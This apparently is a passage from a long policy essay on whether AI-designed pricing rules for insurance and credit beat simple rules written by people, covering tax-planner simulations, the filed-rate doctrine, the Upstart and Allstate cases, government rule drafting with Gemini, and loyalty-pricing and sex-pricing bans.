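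The fairness tax shows the benefit of publishing the formula behind a rule. Its purpose is hard to tell from its 20 rates, but Thibodeau and colleagues published the formula that produced them, so anyone can work out that the tax favours cartels. A committee that cared as much about insurers' profits, and as little about uninsured households, could have written a similar rule and called it a fair balance.

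A written objective also quantifies trade-offs. A legislature could debate, for instance, whether the learned credit tax equalized access enough to justify leaving more people without a loan.

Officials don't have to settle on one objective in advance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a study of climate policy in which researchers trained one policy for each of 100 ways of weighing global temperature against economic output. They kept the policies that no other policy beat on both. An insurance regulator could ask for a similar set of tax schedules, showing how many poorer households each would bring into the market and how much it would cost everyone else. People would then choose among the outcomes the AI had found to be achievable. I think this is the most attractive version of the case.

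American law may allow AI to design pricing rules. Coglianese and Lehr argued on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2017) that an agency could justify a rule by showing that it optimises a well-constructed objective, without proving that the rule causes the improvement. They added that the basic terms of that objective could always be disclosed.

These benefits depend on good records. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require developers to keep all components of an algorithm, including its training data, and make them available for experiments. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Their analysis covers only screening decisions, such as hiring and university admissions, and they expect other uses to need separate analysis.

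Specifying the objective is the hard part of automating price regulation. Coglianese and Lai treat a precisely specified goal as a precondition for automation, but the goals of price regulation conflict. Politicians can sometimes agree on a rule only because they don't have to agree on how much each goal counts. If they had to state those weights, they might debate more honestly, or they might fail to agree on any rule.

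### A wider search

In *Modeling Through*, Calo (2021) describes a shift from muddling to modelling, in which policymakers try out their ideas on a computer. He sees danger in clinging to the status quo but also urges vigilance about the new methods. The main attraction of using AI to design rules is the number of designs it can try. Zheng and colleagues say the AI Economist's training method compares billions of economic designs.

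They tested it on income tax, where economists already had a good formula to beat. The economist Emmanuel Saez showed in 2001 that, under certain assumptions, the best tax rate on an extra dollar at a given income is

(1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

Here G is the value that society places on extra money for people above that income, a describes the shape of the income distribution at that point, and e, the elasticity, measures how strongly incomes respond to tax. The best rate is lower when people respond more to the tax. If G is 0.2 and a is 2, it is 44% when e is 0.5 and 29% when e is 1.

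The AI Economist trains simulated workers and a tax planner together. The workers, four or ten in each simulation, gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses, and they learn by trial and error how to balance income against labour. The planner sets tax rates at the start of each of ten simulated years and learns which rates raise welfare. Training is unstable because each side's learning changes the problem the other faces. Zheng and colleagues made it more stable by first exposing the workers to highly random taxes, so that they could respond sensibly to most rates before the planner began to optimise.

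In a simple economy that meets Saez's assumptions, the planner arrived at nearly the same rates as the formula. In the richer economy, it did better:

| Measure of welfare | Lead over Saez, 4 workers | Lead over Saez, 10 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Equality × productivity | 12% | 8.6% |
| Total utility, weighted towards low earners | 8% | 2% |

The formula did worse because it treats each worker's response separately. In the simulation, a higher tax on the most skilled builder led the builder to buy less wood and stone, which reduced the incomes of the workers who sold them. A standard regression put the elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. Insurance markets have similar links, since one insurer's price affects which customers its rivals get, so a search that accounts for these links has an advantage over a formula that ignores them.

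Later systems replaced these purpose-trained workers and planners with language models. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) drew on US census data to give 100 simulated workers occupations, opinions and skills, and had a small language model decide how many hours each would work. The same model also acted as the planner, changing each tax rate by up to 20 percentage points at a time. With the seven US tax brackets, its schedule produced welfare 93% higher than under actual US rates.

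A schedule the researchers tuned with a more conventional search raised welfare by 114%. Saez's method also beat the planner in a simpler version with three brackets, although Karten and colleagues write in their abstract that their planner improves on Saez. The comparison slightly favors the conventional methods, because they started from the planner's solution. Perhaps the best arrangement is to have an AI find a promising region and older methods refine the solution.

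In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) had a language model set taxes for 50 simulated households over 120 months. The model had no clear advantage in the first 40 months, but later it beat both the Saez formula and the US schedule on a score that multiplies equality by productivity. Inflation settled at about 8%, higher than under the Saez formula. The researchers call that rate healthy, but few central bankers would agree.

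Without taxes, workers in the AI Economist's simulation are at their most productive, but households in TaxAgent's are at their least productive, and more than 10% of them are unemployed. Part of the difference may come from definitions, since TaxAgent measures productivity by average wealth. Even so, a planner would learn opposite lessons from the two simulations about how taxes affect productivity.

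Work on insurance is scarcer. *Government Intervention in Catastrophe Insurance Markets* (Hassan, Sakr and Charpentier, 2022) simulates individuals, insurers and a government, and uses reinforcement learning to estimate the welfare that each of several proposed interventions would produce per dollar spent. The algorithm compared proposals that people supplied, a more modest role than the fairness-tax planner had.

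Some results in this field are implausibly large. In one study the survey describes, a learned tax policy produced a fourfold gain in output per person over the Saez formula and a nineteenfold one over the US income tax. No tax reform could do that, so the figures are mainly evidence about the simulator. Pranjal Rawat, who wrote the survey, considers the AI Economist's results "suggestive rather than decisive". He also points out that when researchers in this field report convergence, they usually mean that further training stopped changing the policy, not that they proved the simulated economy reached an equilibrium.

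Simple methods sometimes outperform more elaborate ones. When one group compared nine learning algorithms for setting US interest rates, a simple one that stores its estimates in a table performed best.

### From simulated firms to real ones

The main objection to this evidence is that it comes from simulated firms and consumers. The Lucas critique, made by the economist Robert Lucas in 1976, is that patterns in past data depend on the policies in force at the time, so a forecast based on them can fail once the policy changes. Data on how insurers set prices without a fairness tax may therefore be a poor guide to how they would set them with one.

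The workers in the AI Economist adapt as the taxes change, which a regression on old data can't capture. Zheng and colleagues reply that the model therefore escapes the critique. They are only partly right, because the workers can choose only from the actions that the programmers gave them.

If the town's officials hold prices at $500 on the hill and $700 in the valley, the insurer makes $100 on each hill household and loses $100 on each valley household. It cannot raise the valley price, but it can drive valley households away by answering their calls slowly and disputing their claims. It saves $1,000 a year for every ten that leave. In MarketSim, firms choose only their prices, so a planner trained there could not learn to prevent this tactic.

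Language models might help, since a simulated manager could think of the slow phone line unprompted. But the simulation must also let the manager act on the idea, and the workers in the LLM Economist choose only their hours. Karten and colleagues instead propose letting the simulated workers vote on who sets the taxes, so that the rules evolve with the economy. That does not address whether real people would respond as the simulated ones do. Rawat also cites a warning that models built by imitating people are unreliable against strategic opponents who expect to be modeled, as large insurers surely would.

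Real insurers have responded to a rule in a way that a simple simulation could miss. *What Constrains Insolvency in Property Insurance?* (Wu, 2025) uses a 2017 policy change to study capital requirements, which set how much money an insurer must hold against losses. For every extra $1 million required, US property insurers held $3.34 million more and raised their prices by 0.218 percentage points. A simulated insurer that held only the minimum would have added $1 million. Real insurers may have wanted to stay well above the minimum, perhaps to protect their credit ratings. *Regulatory Capital and Catastrophe Risk* (Kim) also finds that home insurance prices rose slightly after a reform made it more costly to cover catastrophe-prone areas.

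### How to test a simulated rule

Past reforms like these make it easy to back-test a simulation. Researchers could calibrate it with data from before 2017, have it predict how insurers would respond to the new requirement, and compare the prediction with what Wu found. If the simulation failed, we should have little trust in its predictions about an untried tax. Success would be weaker evidence about how well it predicts the effects of a fairness tax, because such a tax and a capital requirement create different loopholes for insurers.

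Researchers can also test a rule in simulations that were not used to train it. Rawat describes how two economists, Hinterlang and Taenzer, trained an interest-rate rule on a model of the US economy from 1987 to 2007. In that model, the rule cut the central bank's losses, a measure of how far it missed its goals, by more than 35% compared with common rules. The economists then tested their learned rules in eleven other models, where inflation and output again varied less than under the common rules. This is good evidence that the results did not depend only on the quirks of one model, although all the models could contain the same mistake. Researchers could also test the fairness tax this way, using versions of MarketSim where firms choose their quality of service or enter and leave the market.

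Researchers can also test an AI's rules on real people instead of simulated ones. In a 2020 version of the AI Economist, Zheng and colleagues recruited Americans online to play a five-minute version of the game in groups of four. They paid each player $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on income and labour in the game. Each group played under the AI's tax schedule, the Saez schedule, the US schedule and no tax, in random order. The researchers did not retrain the AI, but they cut the income thresholds to a third of their original values because people earned less than the simulated workers.

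The AI learned its tax schedule entirely from simulated workers, but the schedule also performed well with human players, at least within the same game. In the first batch, with 51 usable games, it did about as well as Saez's schedule on equality times productivity and clearly better than no tax. In the second batch, with 60 usable games, it beat all three alternatives on a measure that gives more weight to poorer players.

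However, the experiment left out trade, the main channel through which one worker's taxes affected another's income in the simulation, because the researchers could not build a trading screen that people found usable. The players also walled each other off from the wood and stone, which the simulated workers had not done. To exclude players with connection problems, the researchers dropped 14 of the 125 games because total income was low, even though income was part of what they were measuring. They regard the results as encouraging but do not endorse the tax schedule for a real economy.

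Neither of these tests involved insurers or lenders. A trial of a fairness tax would be the most direct check, but it would be hard to keep small. Taxing only one insurer would not show whether the tax weakens competition between insurers, which is one of the main worries about it. The trial would have to cover every firm in a market, such as all motor insurers in one state, and compare that market with similar ones elsewhere. It would also have to last long enough that insurers could not just behave well until it ended.

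## The case against: official approval can shelter prices nobody can explain

If a fairness tax passed all of those tests and a state adopted it, insurers would have an official score to show customers, journalists and judges. The warning from Thibodeau and colleagues about legitimising opaque pricing would then apply. They don't explain how this would happen, but American law and practice suggest several ways.

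Most of the evidence comes from officials approving firms' own pricing methods under rules that people wrote. It is still relevant to AI-designed rules, because an approved price generally gets the same protection whether a person or an AI designed the rule it was approved under.

### A borrower sues over an approved rate

Landon Rothstein's mortgage contract required him to insure his home against fire and other hazards. He let the insurance lapse, so GMAC Mortgage, which serviced his loan, bought cover from Balboa Insurance and billed him for it, as the contract allowed. State regulators had approved Balboa's rates.

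Rothstein and other borrowers alleged that those bills hid a kickback. They said GMAC bought this kind of insurance only from Balboa, and in return a Balboa affiliate tracked GMAC's loans, which saved GMAC the expense. They saw this as a secret discount that GMAC kept while charging them the full rate. They sued under federal laws against racketeering and mortgage kickbacks.

In *Rothstein v. Balboa Insurance Company* (2015), a federal appeals court ordered the trial judge to dismiss a case whose racketeering claims she had let go ahead. The appeals court did not decide whether there had been any kickbacks. Under the filed-rate doctrine, courts treat a rate that a regulator has approved as reasonable by definition, even if the customer alleges fraud.

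The court gave two reasons. First, to calculate the overcharge, a judge would have to work out what rate the regulators would have approved had they taken the free services into account, and that is the regulators' job. Second, damages would leave the borrowers who sued paying less than those who hadn't, and a class action does not fix that. Quoting an earlier case, the judges wrote that apart from politics and complaints to the agency, "individual ratepayers simply have no role in attacking the reasonableness of filed rates".

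Rothstein's complaint still had results. GMAC went bankrupt and agreed to a settlement that gave the borrowers a $13 million claim against its remaining assets. New York's regulator investigated the free loan tracking and restricted the practice. The doctrine leaves the problem to the regulator, which is sensible as long as the regulator can detect it.

The doctrine also applies when circumstances change after a rate is approved. When lockdowns reduced traffic in 2020, two New York drivers argued that their insurer, GEICO, was keeping a windfall because it paid far fewer claims. GEICO had given customers a 15% credit, which the state had approved but the drivers thought was too small. According to the National Law Review's *Second Circuit Rules That the Filed-Rate Doctrine Bars the Recalculation* (2022), the drivers lost mainly because the state had approved the rates.

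Suppose an AI set the town's permitted price gap at $300, and the insurance department approved a valley price of $750. A valley household that suspected an error in the AI's calculations could not sue the insurer for the difference. It could challenge the department's decision, but even if a court agreed, it would usually send the rule back to the department without awarding the household any money.

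The protection depends on the regulator's powers. In Illinois, motor insurers file their rates with the state, but the state cannot approve or reject them. The Illinois Appellate Court's *Corbin v. Allstate Corp.* (2019) held that such rates get no protection, so three long-standing customers could sue Allstate for allegedly charging them more because they were loyal. The question may not be settled, since GEICO urged the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois to follow a different precedent in *Thomas et al v. GEICO Casualty Company et al* (2023). Some courts also allow claims that an insurer applied its approved rates wrongly, for instance by offering a driver a more expensive policy than the one the driver qualified for.

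In states with strong price controls, an official reviews prices, but customers often can't sue over them. Illinois drivers can sue, but no official reviews their prices. If a state with strong controls handed its reviews to an AI, its customers could end up with no official reviewer and no way to sue.

### Price-fixing and the defence of having followed the rules

Federal antitrust law forbids competitors from fixing prices, but two exemptions can protect insurers. Under the state-action doctrine, firms may act together if a state has clearly chosen to replace competition with regulation and actively supervises the result. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts the "business of insurance" where state law regulates it, except for boycotts, coercion and intimidation.

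Title insurers, which protect home buyers against flaws in the seller's ownership, relied on both. In *Ticor Title Insurance Company v. Federal Trade Commission*, five of the largest did not dispute that they had jointly fixed their fees for searching ownership records, but argued that the law allowed it. The appeals court agreed because it found that the states' regulatory programmes were "staffed, funded and empowered by law".

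In *FTC v. Ticor Title Ins. Co.* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held that there is no immunity without active supervision, and it wanted proof that officials had used their powers. The record showed that they had checked most filings only for arithmetic and some not at all. One rate took effect in Montana although the insurers' rating bureau never supplied the information the state had asked for. In Wisconsin, another filing stayed in force during the seven years the state waited for such information.

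The McCarran-Ferguson argument failed when the case returned to the appeals court, because searching records is not the business of insurance. For activities that do qualify, the state has to do much less for this exemption to apply. In *FTC v. National Casualty*, a 1958 case about misleading insurance advertisements, the Supreme Court found it enough that the states had laws on the subject and did not ask how well they enforced them. Congress withdrew the exemption from most of the health insurance business in January 2021, but motor and home insurance are still covered by it.

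A firm that loses an exemption is more exposed to legal action by the government than by its customers. In *Dolan v. Fidelity National Title Insurance* (2010), a case before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, buyers of title insurance in New York also alleged price-fixing. The trial court had dismissed their case under the filed-rate doctrine.

Insurers that respond separately to the same fairness tax brackets have made no agreement, and antitrust law generally does not punish firms for keeping prices high without one. They would therefore need no exemption for the drift towards a cartel's profits seen in the simulation. But if an AI-designed rule required insurers to share data or use a common pricing model, they would need an exemption, and courts would have to decide whether software that reads every filing counts as active supervision when no official exercises any judgement.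 *Ticor* suggests that it would not, because the Court looked at what the states' officials had actually done.

A firm may also argue that it only did what its regulator had approved. More than 500,000 California drivers joined a case against 21st Century Insurance over two pricing factors they considered illegal. The state's insurance commissioner had approved filings with both factors several times, according to JD Supra's *California Supreme Court Rejects Requests to Depublish MacKay*. In *Mackay v. The Superior Court Of Los Angeles County* (2010), the court ruled that customers could challenge an approved rate only through the insurance department's own procedure, followed by an appeal to the courts. This defence has limits too. In *State Comp. Ins. Fund v. Superior Court* (2001), the California Supreme Court called the question close but refused to extend a similar immunity to a state-run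 insurer sued by an employer.

Lenders have a particularly strong version of this defence. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects a lender that relied in good faith on one of the CFPB's official rules, even if a court later strikes the rule down. If an AI drafted such a rule badly, borrowers who lost money before a court struck it down would have no claim under the Act against lenders that had followed it in good faith.

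### Upstart and the no-action letters

American lenders do not generally need approval for each pricing model, but regulators can reassure them in other ways. Upstart, a California company, built an AI model that considered applicants' education and employment as well as their credit history. In September 2017, the CFPB issued its first no-action letter, telling Upstart that the Bureau's staff had no present intention of recommending action against the company under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In return, Upstart agreed to report on its lending. The letter did not endorse the model, and it did not stop borrowers or state officials from suing.

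Two years later, the Bureau published some results that Upstart had supplied. The model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one would have, and average interest rates were 16% lower. The Bureau added that the tests showed no disparities by race, sex or age that required further analysis.

In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported on quotes it had obtained from Upstart for hypothetical borrowers who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid almost $3,500 more over five years for a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the findings. But in December 2020, the company, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed that Relman Colfax, a civil-rights law firm, would examine the model and publish what it found. The Bureau had just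 given Upstart a second letter, meant to last three years.

Relman Colfax published four reports on Upstart's model between 2021 and 2024. It found that the model approved Black applicants at substantially lower rates than white applicants. It then looked for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that serves the lender's purpose about as well and harms the disadvantaged group less. It found a candidate, but Upstart objected to the loss of accuracy. The final report, in March 2024, recorded an impasse over when a lender should adopt such a model.

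A hypothetical example shows why this is hard to settle. Suppose one model approves 60 of every 100 white applicants and 42 of every 100 Black applicants, and 5.0% of its loans default. A second model approves 60 and 48, and 5.2% of its loans default. A lender could call the extra 0.2 percentage points a real cost, while a monitor could call the difference too small to distinguish from chance. A statistician can estimate the difference, but somebody still has to decide how large an increase in defaults a lender must accept.

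Upstart gave up its second letter in June 2022 so that it could make changes to its model without waiting for the Bureau to review them. A month earlier, the Bureau had complained that some firms in its innovation programmes were publicly claiming benefits it had expressly not given them.

That complaint is very direct evidence that official permission can confer legitimacy, because the firms had treated limited permission as praise. The monitor's findings do not prove that the Bureau was wrong in 2019, because the model and the tests may have changed in between. But the public learned about the gap in approvals from a private agreement that Upstart could have refused. Borrowers now have fewer legal grounds to challenge a lender's model, because the duty to consider a less discriminatory alternative came from the effects test, which the Bureau removed from Regulation B in July 2026.

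### Allstate's algorithm in Maryland

An insurer can also win approval for a price that has little to do with risk. In price optimisation, it charges more to customers who are unlikely to leave. The Markup (2020) reports that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners examined the practice in 2015 and could find no agreed definition of it. The association also found that insurers might base prices on whether customers shop around, ask questions or file complaints, so two drivers with the same risk could pay different amounts for the same cover.

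Allstate told Maryland's regulator that a new risk analysis showed most of its customers there were paying the wrong price. It proposed an algorithm that would move each customer only part of the way to the right one, taking into account how customers react to price changes. The Markup and Consumer Reports analysed the filing and found a simple pattern behind the algorithm's many variables. Among drivers whose risk justified an increase, those already paying the highest premiums could have faced rises of up to 20%, while the limit for the others was 5%.

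Maryland refused the plan as discriminatory. This counts in favour of ordinary review, because officials questioned an elaborate model and did not need to trace every calculation to see that it departed from a simple principle, that premiums should follow risk. Other regulators had acted on the same principle. According to the Consumer Federation of America, 16 states and the District of Columbia had told insurers that price optimisation was illegal.

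But several other states approved the algorithm, and The Markup's reporting does not establish why. Some officials may have missed what it did, and others may have understood it and accepted Allstate's reasons. Either way, approval probably left customers there worse off in court, because a price that Maryland called discriminatory would have counted as reasonable by definition wherever the filed-rate doctrine applied.

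California shows how slowly the remedies work even when they are available. In 2016, two courts accepted that customers had suffered a real injury but paused their cases over price optimisation so that the state's regulators could look into it first (Carlton Fields, *Price Optimization Class Actions Produce First Rulings*, 2016). One of the cases was against Allstate. The Markup (2022) reported that experts in the state's proceedings later accused the company of overcharging its most loyal Californian customers by about $1 billion over a decade, which Allstate denied. The lawsuit was settled for $25 million after nearly nine years. It covered more than 1.2 million policyholders, according to *$25 Million Class Action Settlement Regarding Allstate Auto Insurance Pricing*, an announcement from Tycko & Zavareei, one of the law firms that brought the case, so the settlement averages about $21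 each before legal fees.

The fairness tax does not forbid price optimisation. Firms in MarketSim practise it when they set their prices by what each income group will bear, and Thibodeau and colleagues count it as an advantage that their brackets do not "artificially cap or flatten prices". An insurer could keep charging loyal customers more and still pay the lowest rate of tax if each income group bought from it at a similar rate. Unless the state also kept a ban on price optimisation, its officials would be rewarding such an insurer for fairness while it did what Maryland had refused to allow.

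### Federal rules drafted with Gemini

Regulators' own use of AI can be just as hard to see. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. At a demonstration the month before, a presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. He asked for a topic, typed in keywords and got back a document that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that the text of the regulation was missing.

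The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. By then, the department had used AI on an aviation rule it had yet to publish. It had also lost almost 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer people were left to catch mistakes.

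In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency promoted SweetREX, an AI tool for finding regulations to abolish. An undergraduate had built it on Gemini. According to *FAR from the APA*, a critical commentary by the advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform, officials used it to review more than 1,000 sections of HUD's housing regulations and reportedly to write all of the deregulatory measures at the CFPB, the consumer finance regulator. Staff who disagreed with the tool had to justify themselves in writing, which made its suggestions the default.

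The Bureau told commenters that it did not use AI to write its proposal to drop the effects test. That statement and the claim about SweetREX could both be true, since the claim came from a presentation given some months before the proposal appeared. But outsiders have no good way to check either one.

Courts ordinarily apply a presumption of regularity, which Kranz (2025) describes in *When Government Gets It Right* as the assumption that the government follows the rules and tells the truth. A judge therefore normally accepts an agency's account of how it reached a decision, what evidence it used and why, and is unlikely to check that account unprompted.

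Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law at Ohio State University, thinks AI undermines the basis for that trust. Judges did not need to ask who had drafted a rule when they could assume that the agency controlled the writing. To challenge a rule because an agency used AI improperly, somebody must first know that the agency used it. Dooling (2026) points out in *Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in particular rules, and that AI-written text can pass as human. The presumption of regularity then keeps that use hidden.

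The agency may not know much about the tool. A longer version of the SweetREX commentary, on the blog Notice & Comment, argues that the standard federal process for buying commercial products is poorly suited to making a supplier reveal how it trained its model. If the agency cannot find out what influenced the model's suggestions, it cannot explain those influences to a court.

This protection is far from complete. Kranz also writes that courts have recently begun to question the federal government's explanations. The presumption covers an agency's honesty about its process more than the quality of its reasoning. A court can strike down a rule that ignores an important part of the problem or contradicts the evidence, without proof that an AI wrote it. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, thinks it may also be unlawful for officials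 merely to rubber-stamp a model's draft, but he calls that argument untested.

### What AI adds to an old problem

Supporters of AI-designed rules can fairly reply to much of this that the same protections cover bad rules written by people. The filed-rate doctrine dates from a 1922 railway case, and no AI was involved when states left title insurers' filings unread. Agencies also had outside help with writing rules before chatbots. In *Regulatory Body Shops*, Dooling and Potter describe agencies that hire contractors for this work, often because they lack the staff, and warn that it can weaken an agency's reasoning and create conflicts of interest. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), Ascher himself concedes that none of the risks is entirely new, because senior officials have always had to rely on fallible subordinates.

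Much of the case against AI in regulation is an objection to secrecy. It applies fully to a language model that drafts a rule in private, but much less to a planner whose objective and code are public.

Still, AI reduces the value of a written explanation. Courts and the public judge a rule largely by the reasons an agency gives for it. When those reasons took experts months to write, a thorough explanation was at least some evidence that somebody had thought the problem through. It is much weaker evidence if a model can produce one in 20 minutes. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, the economist James Broughel (2026) expects agencies whose incentives stay the same to use AI for "better-looking justifications rather than better decisions". A polished explanation could help a weak pricing rule survive a court challenge that it might otherwise fail, and the rule could then protect every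 price that officials approve under it.

Montana and Wisconsin failed to supervise a handful of insurers even when people wrote every filing. If AI lets both insurers and regulators produce documents with almost no effort, more text will go unread, while approval will keep the same legal effect.

AI could also make states more likely to make the same mistakes. Different officials reviewed Allstate's algorithm in different states, and Maryland's refusal gave the others a reason to look again. SweetREX and the Transportation Department's tool both ran on Gemini. If most insurance departments likewise bought their rule-writing or reviewing software from one supplier, an error that one department missed would probably get past the others, and perhaps no state would catch it.

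Legislators can address this without a ban, because they decide how much protection approval brings. A state that tried an AI-designed pricing rule could let customers sue over the prices charged under it, much as Illinois drivers can sue over rates that nobody approved. Insurers would object, with some reason, that they could owe damages for following an official formula they had not chosen. The state could pay for the formula's errors itself, which would also give its officials a strong reason to understand the formula before adopting it.

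## The case for simple rules written by people

If a state had to pay for its formula's errors, its officials would need to understand the formula. Supporters of simple rules would start with rules that everybody can understand, and would govern products people can hardly do without through a few public rules that a legislator can defend in a sentence. For example, a health insurer may charge older adults no more than three times what it charges young adults, or a lender may charge nobody more than 36% a year. If rules like these work well enough, regulators don't need rules learned by AI.

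Hepner (2026) made a moral case for common prices to a US Senate committee in August. The testimony was about surveillance pricing, in which firms use personal data to set individual prices. Hepner argued that Americans have long expected the same product to cost everyone about the same, and that fairness partly means stopping one side of a sale from exploiting what it knows about the other.

Actuaries, whose job is to price risk, agree that the public should decide what counts as fair. Their British professional body, the IFoA (2026), told a House of Lords committee that the main question is now which predictions society will let insurers use, rather than whether insurers can predict risk. The IFoA would still rather help particular groups than restrict pricing across a whole market, and gives the example of Flood Re, a British scheme that makes cover affordable for homes at high risk of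 flooding. The $5,000 of vouchers for the town's poorer valley households would work in a similar way.

### A price band for health insurance

Community rating requires insurers to charge everyone in a market the same premium, or to vary it only for a few listed reasons. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 applied a version of it to individual health insurance in the United States. Since 2014, insurers in that market have been barred from basing premiums on health or sex, and they can charge the oldest adults at most three times what they charge the youngest.

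Before the law, the ratio averaged about 5 to 1, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank critical of the 3-to-1 limit. Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of young customers, who cost $2,000 a year each, and older ones, who cost $10,000. To break even under the limit, it must charge $3,000 and $9,000. Young customers then pay 50% more than they cost, and older ones pay 10% less.

Insurers feared that such a jump would drive young people away. They asked to start at 5 to 1 and tighten the band over several years, but the government refused (Insurance Journal, 2013). A later study published by the Commonwealth Fund, a health-policy foundation, compared states where the new rules had changed premiums a lot with states where they had changed them little. People whose premiums fell were slightly more likely to buy individual cover than people whose premiums rose. But every group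 gained cover overall, including the higher-income young men who had the most reason to leave.

The researchers credit the legal requirement to have insurance, the marketing campaign and a change in how people valued being insured, so the band had a lot of help in succeeding. It also relied on subsidies and on risk adjustment, which uses a formula that nobody could justify in a sentence.

Eibner and Saltzman, two researchers at RAND, estimated that loosening the age band to 5 to 1 would bring in few extra young adults, while older adults would pay more and some would lose cover, according to a Commonwealth Fund summary. It would also cost the federal government more. In another Commonwealth Fund analysis, the looser band added 2.5 million people to the individual market, but about half of the increase came from young people leaving their employers' plans. Larger tax credits for the young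 added only 1.1 million people to that market but had a similar effect on the total number of people insured.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, found that the age and sex rules mainly moved costs from some customers to others. Supporters of the band would agree, since it is meant to do that. The two sides disagree about who should pay, and a better optimiser cannot settle that disagreement.

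### Europe's ban on pricing by sex

The EU's ban came from a Court of Justice ruling in March 2011, known as Test-Achats after the Belgian consumer association that brought the case. Clifford Chance's *Client briefing on Test-Achats case judgment* (2011) predicted that the ruling would fundamentally change how insurers calculated premiums in Britain, Germany and several other countries.

Young women bore much of the cost, because they had been paying less than young men for motor insurance. An AA survey reported in ITIJ's *Industry adapts to gender rule* found that young women's premiums in Britain rose by about 12%, while young men's stayed roughly flat. The comparison site Uswitch (2013) reported a 50% rise for women who had just passed their driving test.

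Men's average premiums were 20% higher than women's before the ban and 27% higher by August 2017 (£821 against £649), according to comparison-site figures in Motoring Research's *Car insurance gender gap GROWS since EU equality directive*. Insurers could still charge by car, occupation and driving record, on which men and women differ, so some of the gap may reflect real differences in risk and some may come from proxies for sex.

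A proxy such as occupation can restore the effect of a banned variable such as sex without anybody intending it. Suppose a male builder costs a motor insurer £700 a year, a female builder costs £500, and 95% of builders are men. If the insurer deletes sex from its data and recalculates, it will charge every builder the average cost of £690. A female builder now pays almost the full male price, and men still pay more than women on average because far more of them are builders.

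Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2015), in *How Do Unisex Rating Regulations Affect Gender Differences in Insurance Premiums?*, used a motor insurer's data to compare this standard approach with a price free of such effects. They found that proxies probably influence the premiums of younger and older drivers. The same happens with ethnicity. City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023) describes a motor portfolio in which standard models would overcharge young members of one minority group even though insurers left ethnicity out of the price.

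The City study's remedy is to predict the cost with the protected trait included and then average the trait out. An insurer that gave men and women equal weight would charge every builder £600. But insurers need to know each customer's sex or ethnicity when they build the model, and the IFoA warns that collecting such data raises practical, legal and ethical questions.

A regulator could instead require equal average prices for each group, whatever data the insurer uses. *Algorithmic Pricing with Protected Consumer Characteristics* calls this the "Parity" approach and contrasts it with a ban. Parity would close the British gap by definition, but women with low expected claims would pay more as a result.

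The law firm Pinsent Masons warned that charging builders more could be unlawful indirect discrimination, while the credit-rating agency Fitch considered occupation a valid factor. So even a rule as simple as "ignore the customer's sex" leaves open whether insurers can price by occupation, a hard question that takes data and statistics to answer.

### Britain's ban on charging loyal customers more

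Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) acted against a practice much like the one Maryland had refused to let Allstate adopt. Many home and motor insurers had been "price walking", the FCA's term for raising the price each year for customers who were unlikely to leave. Since 1 January 2022, insurers have not been allowed to charge a renewing customer more than they would charge an equivalent new customer.

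The authority's own economists assessed the effect of the ban in July 2025, in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025). They found that existing home insurance customers paid on average £95 more than new ones before the ban and £49 more afterwards. The motor insurance figures are harder to interpret, because long-standing customers are less risky and should pay less.

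| Motor insurance, average premium | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| New customers | £458 | £569 |
| Existing customers | £437 | £460 |

General inflation pushed up prices for both new and loyal customers, but loyal customers finally got most of the discount their lower risk justified. New customers lost the cheap deals that loyal customers had been paying for.

To separate the ban's effect from inflation, Chan and colleagues compared groups of policies that had been subject to price walking with others that had not. They estimate that the ban cut the average motor premium by £6.63, with a plausible range of £0.68 to £12.59. Over ten years that would save drivers about £1.6 billion, less than the £2.5 billion the FCA had forecast. They found no significant effect on home insurance prices. The firms that volunteered figures also reported higher running costs than the FCA had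 expected. Large firms reported £1.2 million a year instead of £0.7 million.

The ban achieved most of its aims on loyalty pricing but little on the general level of prices. The evaluation also doesn't show who gained, because its data covered policies and not people's circumstances. The winners could be vulnerable customers who struggled to shop around or wealthy ones who never bothered to.

Insurers have found possible ways round the ban. In brand cycling, a firm with several brands attracts customers to one with low prices, raises the price for all its customers, and then starts again with another brand. In tiered pricing, a firm launches a cheaper "bronze" policy for new customers and relabels the existing one "silver". The comparison site Go.Compare counted almost three times as many basic motor policies as before the ban. Some of those may simply have met demand from households short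 of money, and the FCA judges each case separately.

### Caps on interest rates

Imperial China limited interest to 3% a month and punished lenders who charged more with up to 100 blows of a light cane. Many American states now apply the same limit, 36% a year, to payday lenders and similar firms. Supporters hope that a cap will make loans cheaper and keep people out of debt they cannot repay, but lenders may respond by refusing to lend.

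Small loans are the hardest to make profitable under the cap. At 36% a year, a $300 loan repaid in full after three months earns the lender $27, which has to cover the paperwork and the borrowers who default. After Illinois adopted the cap in 2021, several lenders left the state and subprime borrowers got 36% fewer loans, according to a study promoted by AFSA (2023), the lenders' trade association. The law blog Credit Slips (2023), in a post critical of the study's authors, puts the fall at 30% and adds that the average loan to these borrowers grew by 37%, apparently because lenders kept making the larger loans, which could still be profitable.

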